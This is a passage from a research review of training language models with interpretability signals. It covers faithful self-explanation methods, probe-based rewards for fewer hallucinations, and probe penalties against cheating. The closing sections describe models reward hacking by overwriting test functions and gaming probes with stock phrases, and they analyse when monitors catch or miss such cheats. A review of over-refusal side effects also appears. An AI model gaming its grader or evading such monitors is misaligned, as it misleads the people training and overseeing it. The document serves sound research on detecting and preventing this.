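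It is also unclear which decisions the final scores use. Cheah and colleagues write in one place that they evaluate against the trained model's current decisions, and in another that they use decisions collected before training. Their published examples list the same decisions for the starting and trained models, but this could mean either that the decisions were stored or that training hardly changed them, and they did not measure the drift. If the decisions were stored, drift cannot inflate the score, but the score then measures how well the explanations describe the starting model.

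*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis et al., 2026) tested outdated labels directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels taken from the starting model and never updated. In one version, a KL penalty kept the model's behavior close to the starting model's. Some decisions changed anyway, so the researchers could check whether the explanations matched the old behavior or the new.

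With the penalty, where the old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior in 79% of cases for hints on exam questions, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, behavior drifted further and the explanations matched the old labels better. This is surprising and encouraging because the model never received a label based on its new behavior. It seems to have learned to base its explanations on whatever produces its answers. When Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts, the answer and the explanation tended to shift together. The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 for the one trained without it.

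They also refreshed the labels at every step and made a chosen share of them wrong. Explanations tracked current behavior when at least 70% of the labels were right, and collapsed at 60% or below. This threshold isn't general, because labels taken from Llama matched Qwen's behavior in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen trained on them still described itself better than it described Llama, though its accuracy was 69% instead of 88%. Random errors probably do more damage than another model's labels because those labels are systematic.

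Old labels are therefore less of a problem than they first appear, as long as the model's behavior stays close to where it started. Cheah and colleagues do not list a KL penalty, which would help keep it there, among their settings. They trained only on explanations, but this does not guarantee that decisions stay the same. Guo and colleagues also trained only on explanations in their version without a penalty, and that model's decisions drifted.

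### CREDIT: correcting the last line

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own answers after correcting what those answers report about their sources. The prompt contains a question and information that supports a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. The model has to end its response with a line naming any information it relied on, or "none".

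To measure influence, they sample four answers to the same question without the information. The information counts as influential if the original response gave the answer it supports and at most one of the four samples does. It counts as non-influential if at least three of the samples give that answer or the original response did not. They discard cases with exactly two matches. They then replace the last line of the model's response with a correct one, leave the rest unchanged, and fine-tune on the result. If the information was influential, the new line also states that the model would not have given this answer without it.

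Four samples leave some noise. Suppose the supported answer comes up half the time without the information. The number of matches among the four then follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(0\text{ or }1) = \frac{1+4}{16} \approx 31\%, \qquad P(2) = \frac{6}{16} \approx 38\%, \qquad P(3\text{ or }4) = \frac{4+1}{16} \approx 31\%$$

The table repeats this calculation for other rates, assuming that the model gave the supported answer when it had the information. The last column shows how often a single extra answer would lead to the label "influential".

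| Answer recurs without the information | Labeled influential | Discarded | Labeled non-influential | Labeled influential from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 95% | 5% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 25% | 74% | 21% | 5% | 75% |
| 50% | 31% | 38% | 31% | 50% |
| 75% | 5% | 21% | 74% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

The rule works well when the information had almost no effect on the answer or was almost always necessary for it. In between, its labels are close to random, and a yes-or-no label is a poor description of information that made the answer more likely without being necessary. Deterministic decoding, which Cheah and colleagues used in their experiments, removes the sampling noise but still describes these partial effects poorly. With two options, a hint that cuts the probability of an answer from 51% to 49% counts as influential, while one that cuts it from 95% to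 55% does not.

Such cases are uncommon in CREDIT's data, where exactly two matches occurred for 1% to 6% of user suggestions. If every discarded case came from an answer that recurs half the time, such answers would make up at most about 16% of the data (6% divided by 37.5%, the chance that such an answer recurs exactly twice in four tries). Training on labels from one extra answer instead of four gave a balanced accuracy of 0.83 instead of 0.86, a difference within the margin of error.

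Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing gives 0.5. The results for user suggestions on Qwen3-8B are:

| Method | Balanced accuracy of the last line |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 |
| Instruction to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 |
| Training the reasoning to acknowledge influence | 0.50 |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 0.50 |
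| Partial reinforcement-learning variant | 0.51 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

Two repeats with different random seeds reached 0.87 and 0.90. Zhou and colleagues recompute influence from each trained model's own answers, so outdated labels cannot inflate these scores. On a larger and harder set of questions, CREDIT's Qwen3-8B scored 0.79, while eleven frontier models without such training, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

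Training only the reasoning may do little to improve what the user reads. The model in the third row acknowledged influence in its reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but almost none of this acknowledgment appeared in the line shown to the user.

Crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it also scores well, at 0.76 to 0.89 overall. Testing only on answers that agree with the suggestion is fairer, because this rule cannot beat chance there. On those answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model learned something beyond matching, but less than its overall score suggests.

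Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of the model's remaining false attributions. In 48 of them, the model credited a suggestion that matched its answer, though it would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

### Why the reinforcement-learning variant stalled

Zhou and colleagues also tried Cheah and colleagues' reward, without success, but they left out three parts of the original set-up. They did not balance the data, they trained on the whole response instead of only the explanation, and they measured influence separately for each rollout. They rightly draw no conclusion about the original method. The failure is still useful because each of these changes gives the model a way to earn the reward without improving its explanations.

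About 79% of rollouts were non-influential, so a model that always wrote "none" already received an average reward of about 0.79. The starting model almost never credited a suggestion, and the rate of crediting one stayed at 2% to 5% of influential rollouts. At a rate of 3%, about 78% of groups of eight rollouts contain no example for GRPO to reinforce ($0.97^8 \approx 0.78$).

GRPO can also teach the model to resist suggestions instead of disclosing their influence. Suppose all eight rollouts end with "none", but three of them adopted the user's suggestion because of the hint. Those three get a reward of 0 and the other five get 1, so GRPO makes the five more likely. This is probably part of what happened, since the share of correct answers during training rose from 63% to 79%. Most users would welcome that change, but it doesn't improve the explanations.

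The general form of this problem appears in work by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, who reward agreement between a model's description of its behavior and the behavior itself. If the model samples an explanation $e$ and a behavior $y$ separately, and $\phi(e,y)$ measures their agreement, the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(e,y)\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e)}_{\text{change the explanation}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{change the behavior}}\big)\Big]$$

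A trainer can train only the explanations or only the behavior. Pres and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote rules describing the requests it refuses. A second model then wrote requests that Llama would refuse according to those rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% after training only the explanations. Training only the behavior cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

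A model can also make its explanations agree with its behavior in trivial ways. The explanations often became a rule like "be safe", which fits almost any behavior, and a model that always refuses could truthfully report that it always refuses. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions, used judges with conflicting ethical views, and penalized needless refusals. The data also had to include requests on both sides of the rule, because a vague rule scored as well as a precise one when a model complied with nearly everything.

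Hase and Potts found a milder version of the same effect when they replaced the cues with more varied changes to the question. Training made answers about 2 percentage points easier to predict. On two of four datasets, this gain came from the answers becoming more consistent, and the reasoning contributed nothing extra.

### Correcting explanations or rewarding them

Hase and Potts compared the two approaches most directly, using the same test for both. In one approach, the model rewrites its failed reasoning to acknowledge the cue and is trained on the rewrites that pass. In the other, it samples eight attempts and learns from both the good and bad ones without rewriting them.

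The measure of success was the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that a monitor flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. Rewriting reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. On types of cue absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning levelled off around 67%.

Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it about the same length. Cheah and colleagues' explanations became shorter under a similar reward. The difference may come from the starting point. Longer reasoning gives a second model more to work with, but in Cheah and colleagues' test, each extra sentence is another chance to mention a word that didn't influence the answer.

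Rewriting has an advantage only when a correct explanation is easy to write. When the question contains a cue, the model can add one sentence about it, and nearly all rewrites pass. When the changes to the question were more varied, only 70% to 80% passed after ten attempts, so Hase and Potts combined rewriting with 16 samples per question.

### How far the training transfers

Neither approach reliably teaches a model to disclose whatever changed its answer. Training CREDIT on user suggestions alone lowered Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit the user or nobody. Training on four kinds of information raised accuracy on search results to 0.84. It also improved accuracy on some kinds the model had not seen, such as tags in the question's metadata (0.51 to 0.75), but accuracy on notes in the system prompt, the hidden instructions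 a developer gives a model, stayed at about 0.63.

Hase and Potts also found that training on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, raised their measure only from 53% to 57%. For cues in favor of an answer, the same model's score rose from 34% to 72%.

Other studies found broader transfer on simpler tasks. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed each word of a text in turn to find the one that mattered most to the prediction, then trained models to name it. A model trained this way also became better at rewriting the text to reverse its own prediction. But on a sentiment task, removing the word that their smaller model named changed the prediction in only 30% of cases, up from 12%. The figure was only 34% even for the training examples, probably because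 many predictions do not depend on any single word.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o to report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision. The training raised the correlation between the reported and actual weights from 0.54 to 0.74. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models can learn to explain their own internals more accurately than other models can. Both results make it more plausible that such training draws on real information about the model, not only on patterns in the prompt.

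For a single answer, though, rerunning the model is more accurate than asking it for an explanation. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one extra run without the suggestion recovers their four-sample labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat inflated because the extra run is one of the four samples. A trained explanation is most useful where a rerun is impractical, such as when a prompt contains many sources or a user sees only one response.

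## Probe readings as rewards for fewer hallucinations

Rerunning a model can show whether a hint changed its answer, but not whether the answer is true. Language models often hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as fact. Catching these hallucinations usually takes a web search, so using reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct them would take millions of searches. Prasad and colleagues instead trained probes on a large set of checked claims and used the probes' readings as the reward. They called this method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

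### From web searches to probes

The labels came from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini picked out the checkable claims, such as names, dates and citations, and looked each one up on the web in two separate runs. When the runs disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported.

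Gemma then received each unsupported claim again, with a note that a grader had flagged it. It had to maintain the claim, correct it, or retract it without offering a replacement. It maintained 39% of the false claims, and only 15% of its corrections were right. Retractions were more successful, at 69%.

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has succeeded. All four combine activations from many tokens, so they are larger than the weighted sums researchers often use as probes.

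For each training batch, the current model writes 512 answers, and the probes select 1,024 claims whose estimated probability of being false is at least 0.7. The model makes 32 attempts to deal with each claim, and the trainer compares their rewards much as GRPO does. Only these attempts earn a reward, so any improvement in the original answers is a side effect.

### The full reward

A probe could give a high reading to gibberish, so a frozen copy of Gemma first checks each attempt in ordinary text. It judges whether the attempt is readable, whether it does what the model said it would do, and whether it is specific. A correction must name the error and give a replacement, and a retraction must make clear which part of the claim it withdraws. An attempt also fails if it mentions the training set-up, for instance by referring to "the grader". None of these checks tests whether the new text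 is true. The reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-0.2 & \text{if unreadable, badly formatted or too long}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if it fails another check}\\[2pt] \operatorname{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}) & \text{for a correction}\\[2pt] 0.65\,\operatorname{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}}-\lambda) & \text{for a retraction}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{fixed}}$ and $p_{\text{retracted}}$ are the probes' estimates of the probability that the attempt succeeded, and "clip" limits a value to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. The model therefore gains nothing by raising an estimate above 0.95. A stricter check caps the reward at 0.65 for a correction that is less precise than the original claim, such as one that replaces an exact date with a century.

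The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the model from always retracting. Prasad and colleagues wanted 60% corrections and 40% retractions, so after each step they update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.2\,(\hat r - 0.4)$$

where $\hat r$ is the current share of retractions. Suppose the model could retract a claim with an estimated success of 80% or correct it with an estimated success of 40%. At $\lambda = 0$, the retraction earns $0.65 \times 0.8 = 0.52$ and the correction earns 0.40. If 70% of attempts are retractions, $\lambda$ rises by 0.06 per step and reaches 0.3 after five steps. The same retraction then earns only $0.65 \times 0.5 = 0.325$, so the correction is the better choice.

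The table gives the published outcomes for false claims that the probes caught, averaged over three training runs, with one attempt per claim.

| Training step | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

By step 60, the model had learned to retract but was slightly worse at correcting. The rising penalty probably caused the reversal by step 96, after which both rates improved together.

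### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model cannot raise its reward by changing its own activations. Freezing the network does not stop the model from finding words that mislead the probe. The frozen network and probe together are much like an ordinary reward model, a network trained to predict a grader's verdict, except that only the probe's parameters learn from the verdicts. Ordinary reward models can also be gamed through text. Prasad and colleagues argue that learning to correct claims was easier here than evading the probe, but they accept that more optimization could change this. Critics of Goodfire's wider program expect that it will. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, for example, warns that optimizing against an interpretability method eventually degrades it.

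### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test prompts, comes from running the trained model together with the probes, which monitor the text as the model writes it. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 attempts to deal with it. The system selects the most common action among the 32, uses the probes to pick the best attempt of that kind, and inserts it into the answer. The model continues from there.

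The full results make it possible to express the reduction in false claims per answer:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Same, after crediting the claims they fixed or withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

Using the trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points of the reduction. The largest part comes from the effect of inserted corrections on later text. A model that has just corrected an error is less likely to build on it, and may also become more careful generally. Answers with insertions contain fewer claims (59 instead of 63), but at the usual error rate, four fewer claims would account for only about one of the six false claims that disappear at this stage.

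Much of this effect does not require reinforcement learning. With the same probes and insertions, the original Gemma already had 31% fewer hallucinations, so training added about 27 points. The trained model reached about a 57% reduction with a single attempt per claim, so using 32 attempts added little. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions reached a 39% reduction in one run, but it did not reduce hallucinations in the model's normal writing. Reinforcement learning did clearly better, perhaps because the model also learns from failed attempts and trains on its current mistakes.

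The probes catch 56% of the false claims in these answers (recall), and 85% of the claims they flag are false (precision). The model fixes 22% of the false claims the probes catch, correctly retracts 36% and mishandles the other 42%.

The other 15% of flagged claims are true. Gemma kept 37% of these before training and essentially none afterward, because only corrections and retractions can earn a reward above zero. The loss is about 0.9 true claims per answer, which the 58% figure already accounts for. Following the probe is reasonable when it is right 85% of the time, but the model would give up true claims just as readily on subjects where the probe is less accurate.

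Insertions can also disrupt an answer. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first made a valid correction about what the government had seized. It later retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept describing the case and withdrawing what it had written. This kind of breakdown occurred in about 3% of answers.

### Cost against a language-model grader

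Gemini with web search could have scored every attempt directly. At $35 per thousand searches, 300 training steps would have cost

$$32{,}768 \times 300 \times \frac{\$35}{1{,}000} = \$344{,}064$$

in search fees alone. The actual reward computation for those steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, at $2.40 per GPU-hour, for a total of $3,818. Goodfire's summary of the work gives a different figure, about $2,500 for all 360 steps, but either way the probes were roughly a hundred times cheaper to run.

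This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked about 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and graded another 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, those 1.65 million requests would cost about $58,000, bringing the total for the probes to about $62,000. That is between five and six times cheaper than Gemini for a single training run. The saving would be larger if later runs can reuse the probes, but smaller if a more accurate reward needs fewer samples, which seems likely but nobody has measured.

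Gemma could also rate its own attempts at corrections, without search fees. Prasad and colleagues had the original model make 256 attempts to fix or retract each false claim, then compared two ways of choosing among them. Choosing by probe score gave a successful fix or retraction 34% of the time, compared with 22% for Gemma's own ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 and 17% for a single attempt. A model they had earlier trained on Gemma's ratings hallucinated more.

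They take the gap as a sign that Gemma's activations contain information that is missing from its answers when prompted. That may be right, but the probes were also trained on more than 600,000 graded examples, while Gemma got only a prompt. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades would be a fairer comparison. Another baseline, which takes little compute, is the model's confidence in its own output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that this confidence detected hallucinations better than activation probes did in every model it tested above 410 million parameters.

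### Checks for gaming

Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it did not use the easiest way to reduce false claims, which is to make fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, which suggests that the writing did not get noticeably worse.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These scores may not reflect all the damage. Prasad and colleagues' test software gave the original Gemma 23% on a mathematics benchmark where its published score is 84%, so the 23% probably depended largely on whether the software could read the model's answers.

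When the reward probes chose among 32 attempts, the success rate was 55% whether they ran on the trained model's own activations or the frozen copy's. The probe that detects false claims caught 62% of them in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, although this fell to 56% once corrections were inserted. These results are good evidence that training left the relevant activations mostly intact. But the reward never encouraged changes to them, so the results do not show that the probes would still work after training that did.

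Another way to check for gaming is to measure how much the probes still help after training. Using them to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the original model's success rate from 17% to 31%, but raised the trained model's only from 52% to 55%. The trained model may have already learned most of what it can from the probes, or its attempts may have become too similar for the choice to matter. Either way, further training on the same probes would probably bring less real improvement and more risk of gaming.

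The strongest evidence against gaming of the probes is that Gemini, which did not score attempts during training, rated many more of them successful afterward. Text written to satisfy the probes also passed a check that used web search.

However, Gemini also labeled the probes' training data, so the evaluation cannot detect mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. Suppose 5% of the original model's corrections are right, and another 5% are wrong but Gemini marks them as right because they give a precise date and a plausible source. The probe learns to score both kinds highly. If training then triples both, the measured rate of successful corrections rises from 10% to 30%, but half of that gain is false. Gemini also judged the blind comparison, so that comparison would not reveal a shared bias toward this style either.

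Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves, so Gemini's labels are unlikely to be mostly wrong. This check is less useful for finding errors that were rare at the start but that training made common. Finding those errors would require people or a different model to check the trained model's final answers.

### A probe reward that failed

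In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiments with the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, training on a probe made the model much worse. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and a single linear probe at the point where the model finishes its reasoning. The probe predicted whether the next answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98. They used its reading as the entire reward and trained for 100 steps from two starting points.

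| Starting model | Probe reading | Score from the exact checker | Accuracy of first answer in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained with rewards for correct answers | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Only fine-tuned on examples | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

Yeung and Ramaswamy summarize the losses as 25 and 22 points, but the 25 is based on the checker's score and the 22 on first-answer accuracy. When both are measured by first-answer accuracy, the losses are 31 and 22 points.

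The model had learned to sound methodical. In the data used to train the probe, correct solutions more often contained stock phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of these phrases. In the model trained only on correct answers, 15% of outputs contained at least three kinds, and the correlation with correctness was 0.32. In the second probe-trained model, every output contained at least three kinds, and the correlation was 0.03. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, this model worked through the usual steps and then answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

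Yeung and Ramaswamy also called their reference copy frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in every round, so the probe's reading of a given text could change during training, unlike in RLFR. This probably was not the main cause of the failure. The model gamed the probe by writing stock phrases, and a copy frozen at the start would most likely have rewarded them too.

Other differences seem more important:

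- **Harder training examples for the probe.** Nearly three quarters of the corrections that RLFR's correction probe learned from had failed, often in the same format as the successful ones. The format alone could not tell it much. The Countdown probe could get a long way on style.
- **An honest way to earn the reward.** Gemma could raise its reward by admitting that it was unsure, which requires little new ability. A small model that cannot solve a Countdown puzzle has no such option.
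- **Tighter limits on the text.** RLFR checked the form of each attempt, capped the probe's reading at 0.95, used a KL penalty with 20 times the weight, and had a learning rate a tenth as high.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, and the models also differ 24-fold in size. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer the less it influences training. This fits their experiments but does not explain RLFR, where the probes supplied most of the reward.

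The collapse did not occur when the reward was the probe's reading multiplied by the exact checker's score. The checker gives a well-formed wrong answer 0.1, so the reward for such an answer could not exceed 0.1, however high the probe's reading was. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This safeguard requires a checker that has access to the right answer. RLFR's checks of form also limit the reward, but a fluent, specific falsehood passes them.

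Another option is to keep the checker as the reward and subtract the average probe reading of the other rollouts as a baseline. Gaming the probe would then not increase the model's reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this but did not run the comparison. The probe was most useful without further training, when using its readings to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

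They also tested whether training had made the probe's direction part of how the model computes its answers. Before training, pushing the activations in that direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random one. After training, at one of the three strengths tested, accuracy was 8 points higher with a push in the probe's direction than with a random push. They call this a sign that the direction had become causal, but the difference could easily be noise, since each test had only 97 examples and the untrained model had shown a 7-point gap the other way.

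### Correcting a reward with interpretability scores

An interpretability score can also adjust an existing reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire paper, did this with preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. Models trained on such data also pick up accidental differences between the two, such as more bold text in the preferred responses. If $s$ measures how strongly a response $y$ expresses an unwanted trait, the corrected reward is $r - \lambda s$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and a starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy becomes

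$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda\, s(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a response that scores one unit higher on the trait becomes $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ times as likely as it would be without the correction. A negative $\lambda$ makes the trait more common. The score can come from a probe, the model's activation along a chosen direction, or a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks activations into many features, with only a few active at a time.

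They trained on Dolci, an open dataset from the research institute Ai2, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both responses already exist, so training requires no sampling. This means the model can't produce new text during training that the probe misjudges, as it can in RLFR, but it can still learn from the probe's errors on the existing text.

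Those errors were common in the experiments on formatting. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress five habits one at a time, including bold text, tables and emojis, and measured the results with a simple text search. Correcting the reward was among the best methods for reducing formatting overall, but a correction aimed at one habit usually reduced the others too. The linear probes had apparently learned to detect heavy formatting in general. Features from sparse autoencoders were more selective but had a weaker effect.

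The clearest success was in safety. DPO on Dolci had made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, correcting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. These results come from separate benchmarks, not from the score itself.

The method did much less for narrow habits. Bhalla and colleagues tried several interventions against questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, inventing links to sensitive resources, and flattery in answers about physics. Only the invented links showed a statistically significant improvement, even with the best intervention for each habit. They suggest that the other habits are too entangled with broader ones. On general tests of flattery, a moderate correction only returned the model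 to its pre-DPO level, and a much stronger one lowered its other abilities without reducing flattery further.

Amplifying a trait was easier. As the weight on a playfulness reward increased, the model became steadily more playful and its benchmark scores fell roughly linearly. A trainer can therefore choose how much ability to give up for more of the trait.

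## Probe penalties against cheating on coding tasks

In RLFR, a high probe reading earns the model a reward. A probe can also take away reward that a model earned by cheating. Coding problems suit this use because a program grades the answers, and exploiting flaws in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking, may be easier than solving the problem. The interpretability score is the probe's estimate of whether a rollout cheats, and the target property is honest problem solving.

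### A benchmark with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built a small benchmark in which a model learns to cheat without encouragement. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. Because of a deliberate flaw, if the model defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. The model gets 0.5 points for correctly formatted code and 3 more if the tests pass, even if it wrote those tests itself.

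Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of evaluation problems, meaning its code passed its own tests but failed the real ones. On another 14%, it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct. Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated.

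Wong and colleagues compared two ways of using a monitor, meaning anything that flags rollouts as cheating. A *penalty* lowers a flagged rollout's reward, here by 3 points, which cancels the gain from passing the tests. *Screening* removes the flagged rollout from the update.

Suppose the model writes four rollouts for one prompt. One solves the problem, two fail honestly, and one cheats. If the monitor flags only the cheat, GRPO computes these advantages:

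| Rollout | Original reward | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 3.5 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Each honest failure | 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Cheat | 3.5 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | Removed |

Without a monitor, GRPO reinforces the cheat as strongly as the real solution. Screening prevents that but does not discourage cheating. With a penalty of 3, GRPO discourages the cheat, but no more than it discourages an honest failure. Even this depends on the one honest attempt that succeeded, because if all three honest attempts had failed, the penalized cheat would have the same reward as the others and every advantage would be zero.

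### Results over three seeds

When perfect labels served as the monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised Wong and colleagues.

Penalties from a linear probe gave 0% cheating in all three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of rollouts correctly during training. A simulated monitor was made 90% accurate by randomly flipping some of the true labels. With penalties from this monitor, the model learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. Screening with the probe also failed in one of three runs. A language-model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) was right only about half the time, but using it as a penalty still gave some protection. When the judge was used for screening, the model cheated in two of three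 runs.

In six penalty runs between them, the simulated monitor failed once and the probe never did. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect early signs of cheating, but chance is a simpler explanation. If the two were equally good, a single failure would occur with the simulated monitor half the time.

The probe's 80% accuracy also gives almost no indication of how many cheats it would catch. Each run produced 51,200 rollouts, and with the probe penalty at most three of them involved cheating. Nearly all of the probe's errors were therefore false alarms, and its accuracy mostly measures how often it left honest rollouts unflagged. Despite its false alarms, the judge caught about 85% to 95% of cheats.

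Missed cheats do the most damage on problems the model cannot solve. In a group of 16 attempts with no honest solution, a single missed cheat gets an advantage of 3.87, and no other attempt gets a positive advantage. False alarms mainly interfere with learning to code. Across the runs, a monitor's accuracy correlated with final coding performance (0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening) but not significantly with cheating.

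Screening has two further weaknesses. In the failed probe run, the probe came to flag more than half of the rollouts, so the few cheats it missed made up much of the remaining training data. Screening can fail even with perfect labels, because a correct solution that also overwrites the tests is not labeled a cheat. Such rollouts keep their reward, so overwriting tests becomes more common. When the same researchers later repeated perfect screening with ten seeds, four runs learned to cheat.

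A run without a probe took about 3 hours on four H200 GPUs. A run with a probe took about 3.5 hours on five and cost roughly $60. On the funding site Manifund, Wong lists $7,909 in computing costs for the whole project, including $884 for the judge. Another researcher reports there that the code replicates.

### Ten seeds and three environments

An intermediate version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical environment and found that its best interventions matched training without the loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. The full paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten seeds and found instead that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance.

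| Environment | Flaw in the reward | What the probe learned to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The model can replace the tests | Deception |
| Medical chat | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess | Sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) |
| Biographies | Detail counts twice as much as accuracy | Hallucination |

Most experiments used probes trained on other datasets, because developers usually won't have examples of a cheat before it appears. The basic penalty, applied when the coding probe's score crossed a threshold, failed in most runs. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors are random, so they have no pattern for the model to learn.

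The paper also varied the threshold, choosing values that gave 1%, 5% or 10% false positives on the probe's own validation data. On coding rollouts the rates were quite different, and some arithmetic helps to explain what followed. Suppose the monitor catches a share $r$ of cheats and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts. Let $P$ be the penalty and $s$ the share of honest attempts that succeed. If cheats always pass the tests, the average rewards are

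$$\text{cheating: } 0.5 + 3 - rP, \qquad \text{honesty: } 0.5 + 3s - fP$$

so honesty pays better when $(r-f)P > 3(1-s)$. The last two columns give the success rate at which this happens.

| Threshold | Cheats caught | Honest rollouts flagged | Accuracy | Success rate needed, penalty of 3 | Success rate needed, penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 67% | 88% | 76% |
| 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 76% | 59% | 17% |
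| 10% | 88% | 39.7% | 70% | 52% | 3% |

Qwen3-4B started at about 20%. By this estimate, a penalty of 3 is too small at every threshold, and a penalty of 6 is enough only at the two looser ones. Accuracy would be a poor way to choose a threshold, because the strictest is almost as accurate as the loosest but misses seven cheats in eight.

The experiments show the same tendency. The researchers tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points. Small or rare penalties did nothing to stop cheating, while larger penalties and looser thresholds suppressed it more often. They also tried a proportional penalty, which rises with the probe's reading and so lowers the reward for almost every rollout. At the largest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model stopped trying to solve the problems.

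Using easier problems can also raise the success rate. On a set where the model could already solve about half the problems, it learned to cheat in 60% of runs without a monitor, compared with all such runs on the standard set.

The paper turns these findings into advice:

- Set thresholds to catch most cheats, and accept many false alarms.
- With probes, screen flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them, because penalties can change the activations that the probe reads.
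- Where possible, train the probe on examples from the environment itself.
- Choose judges by how well they hold up during training, and prefer more capable ones.
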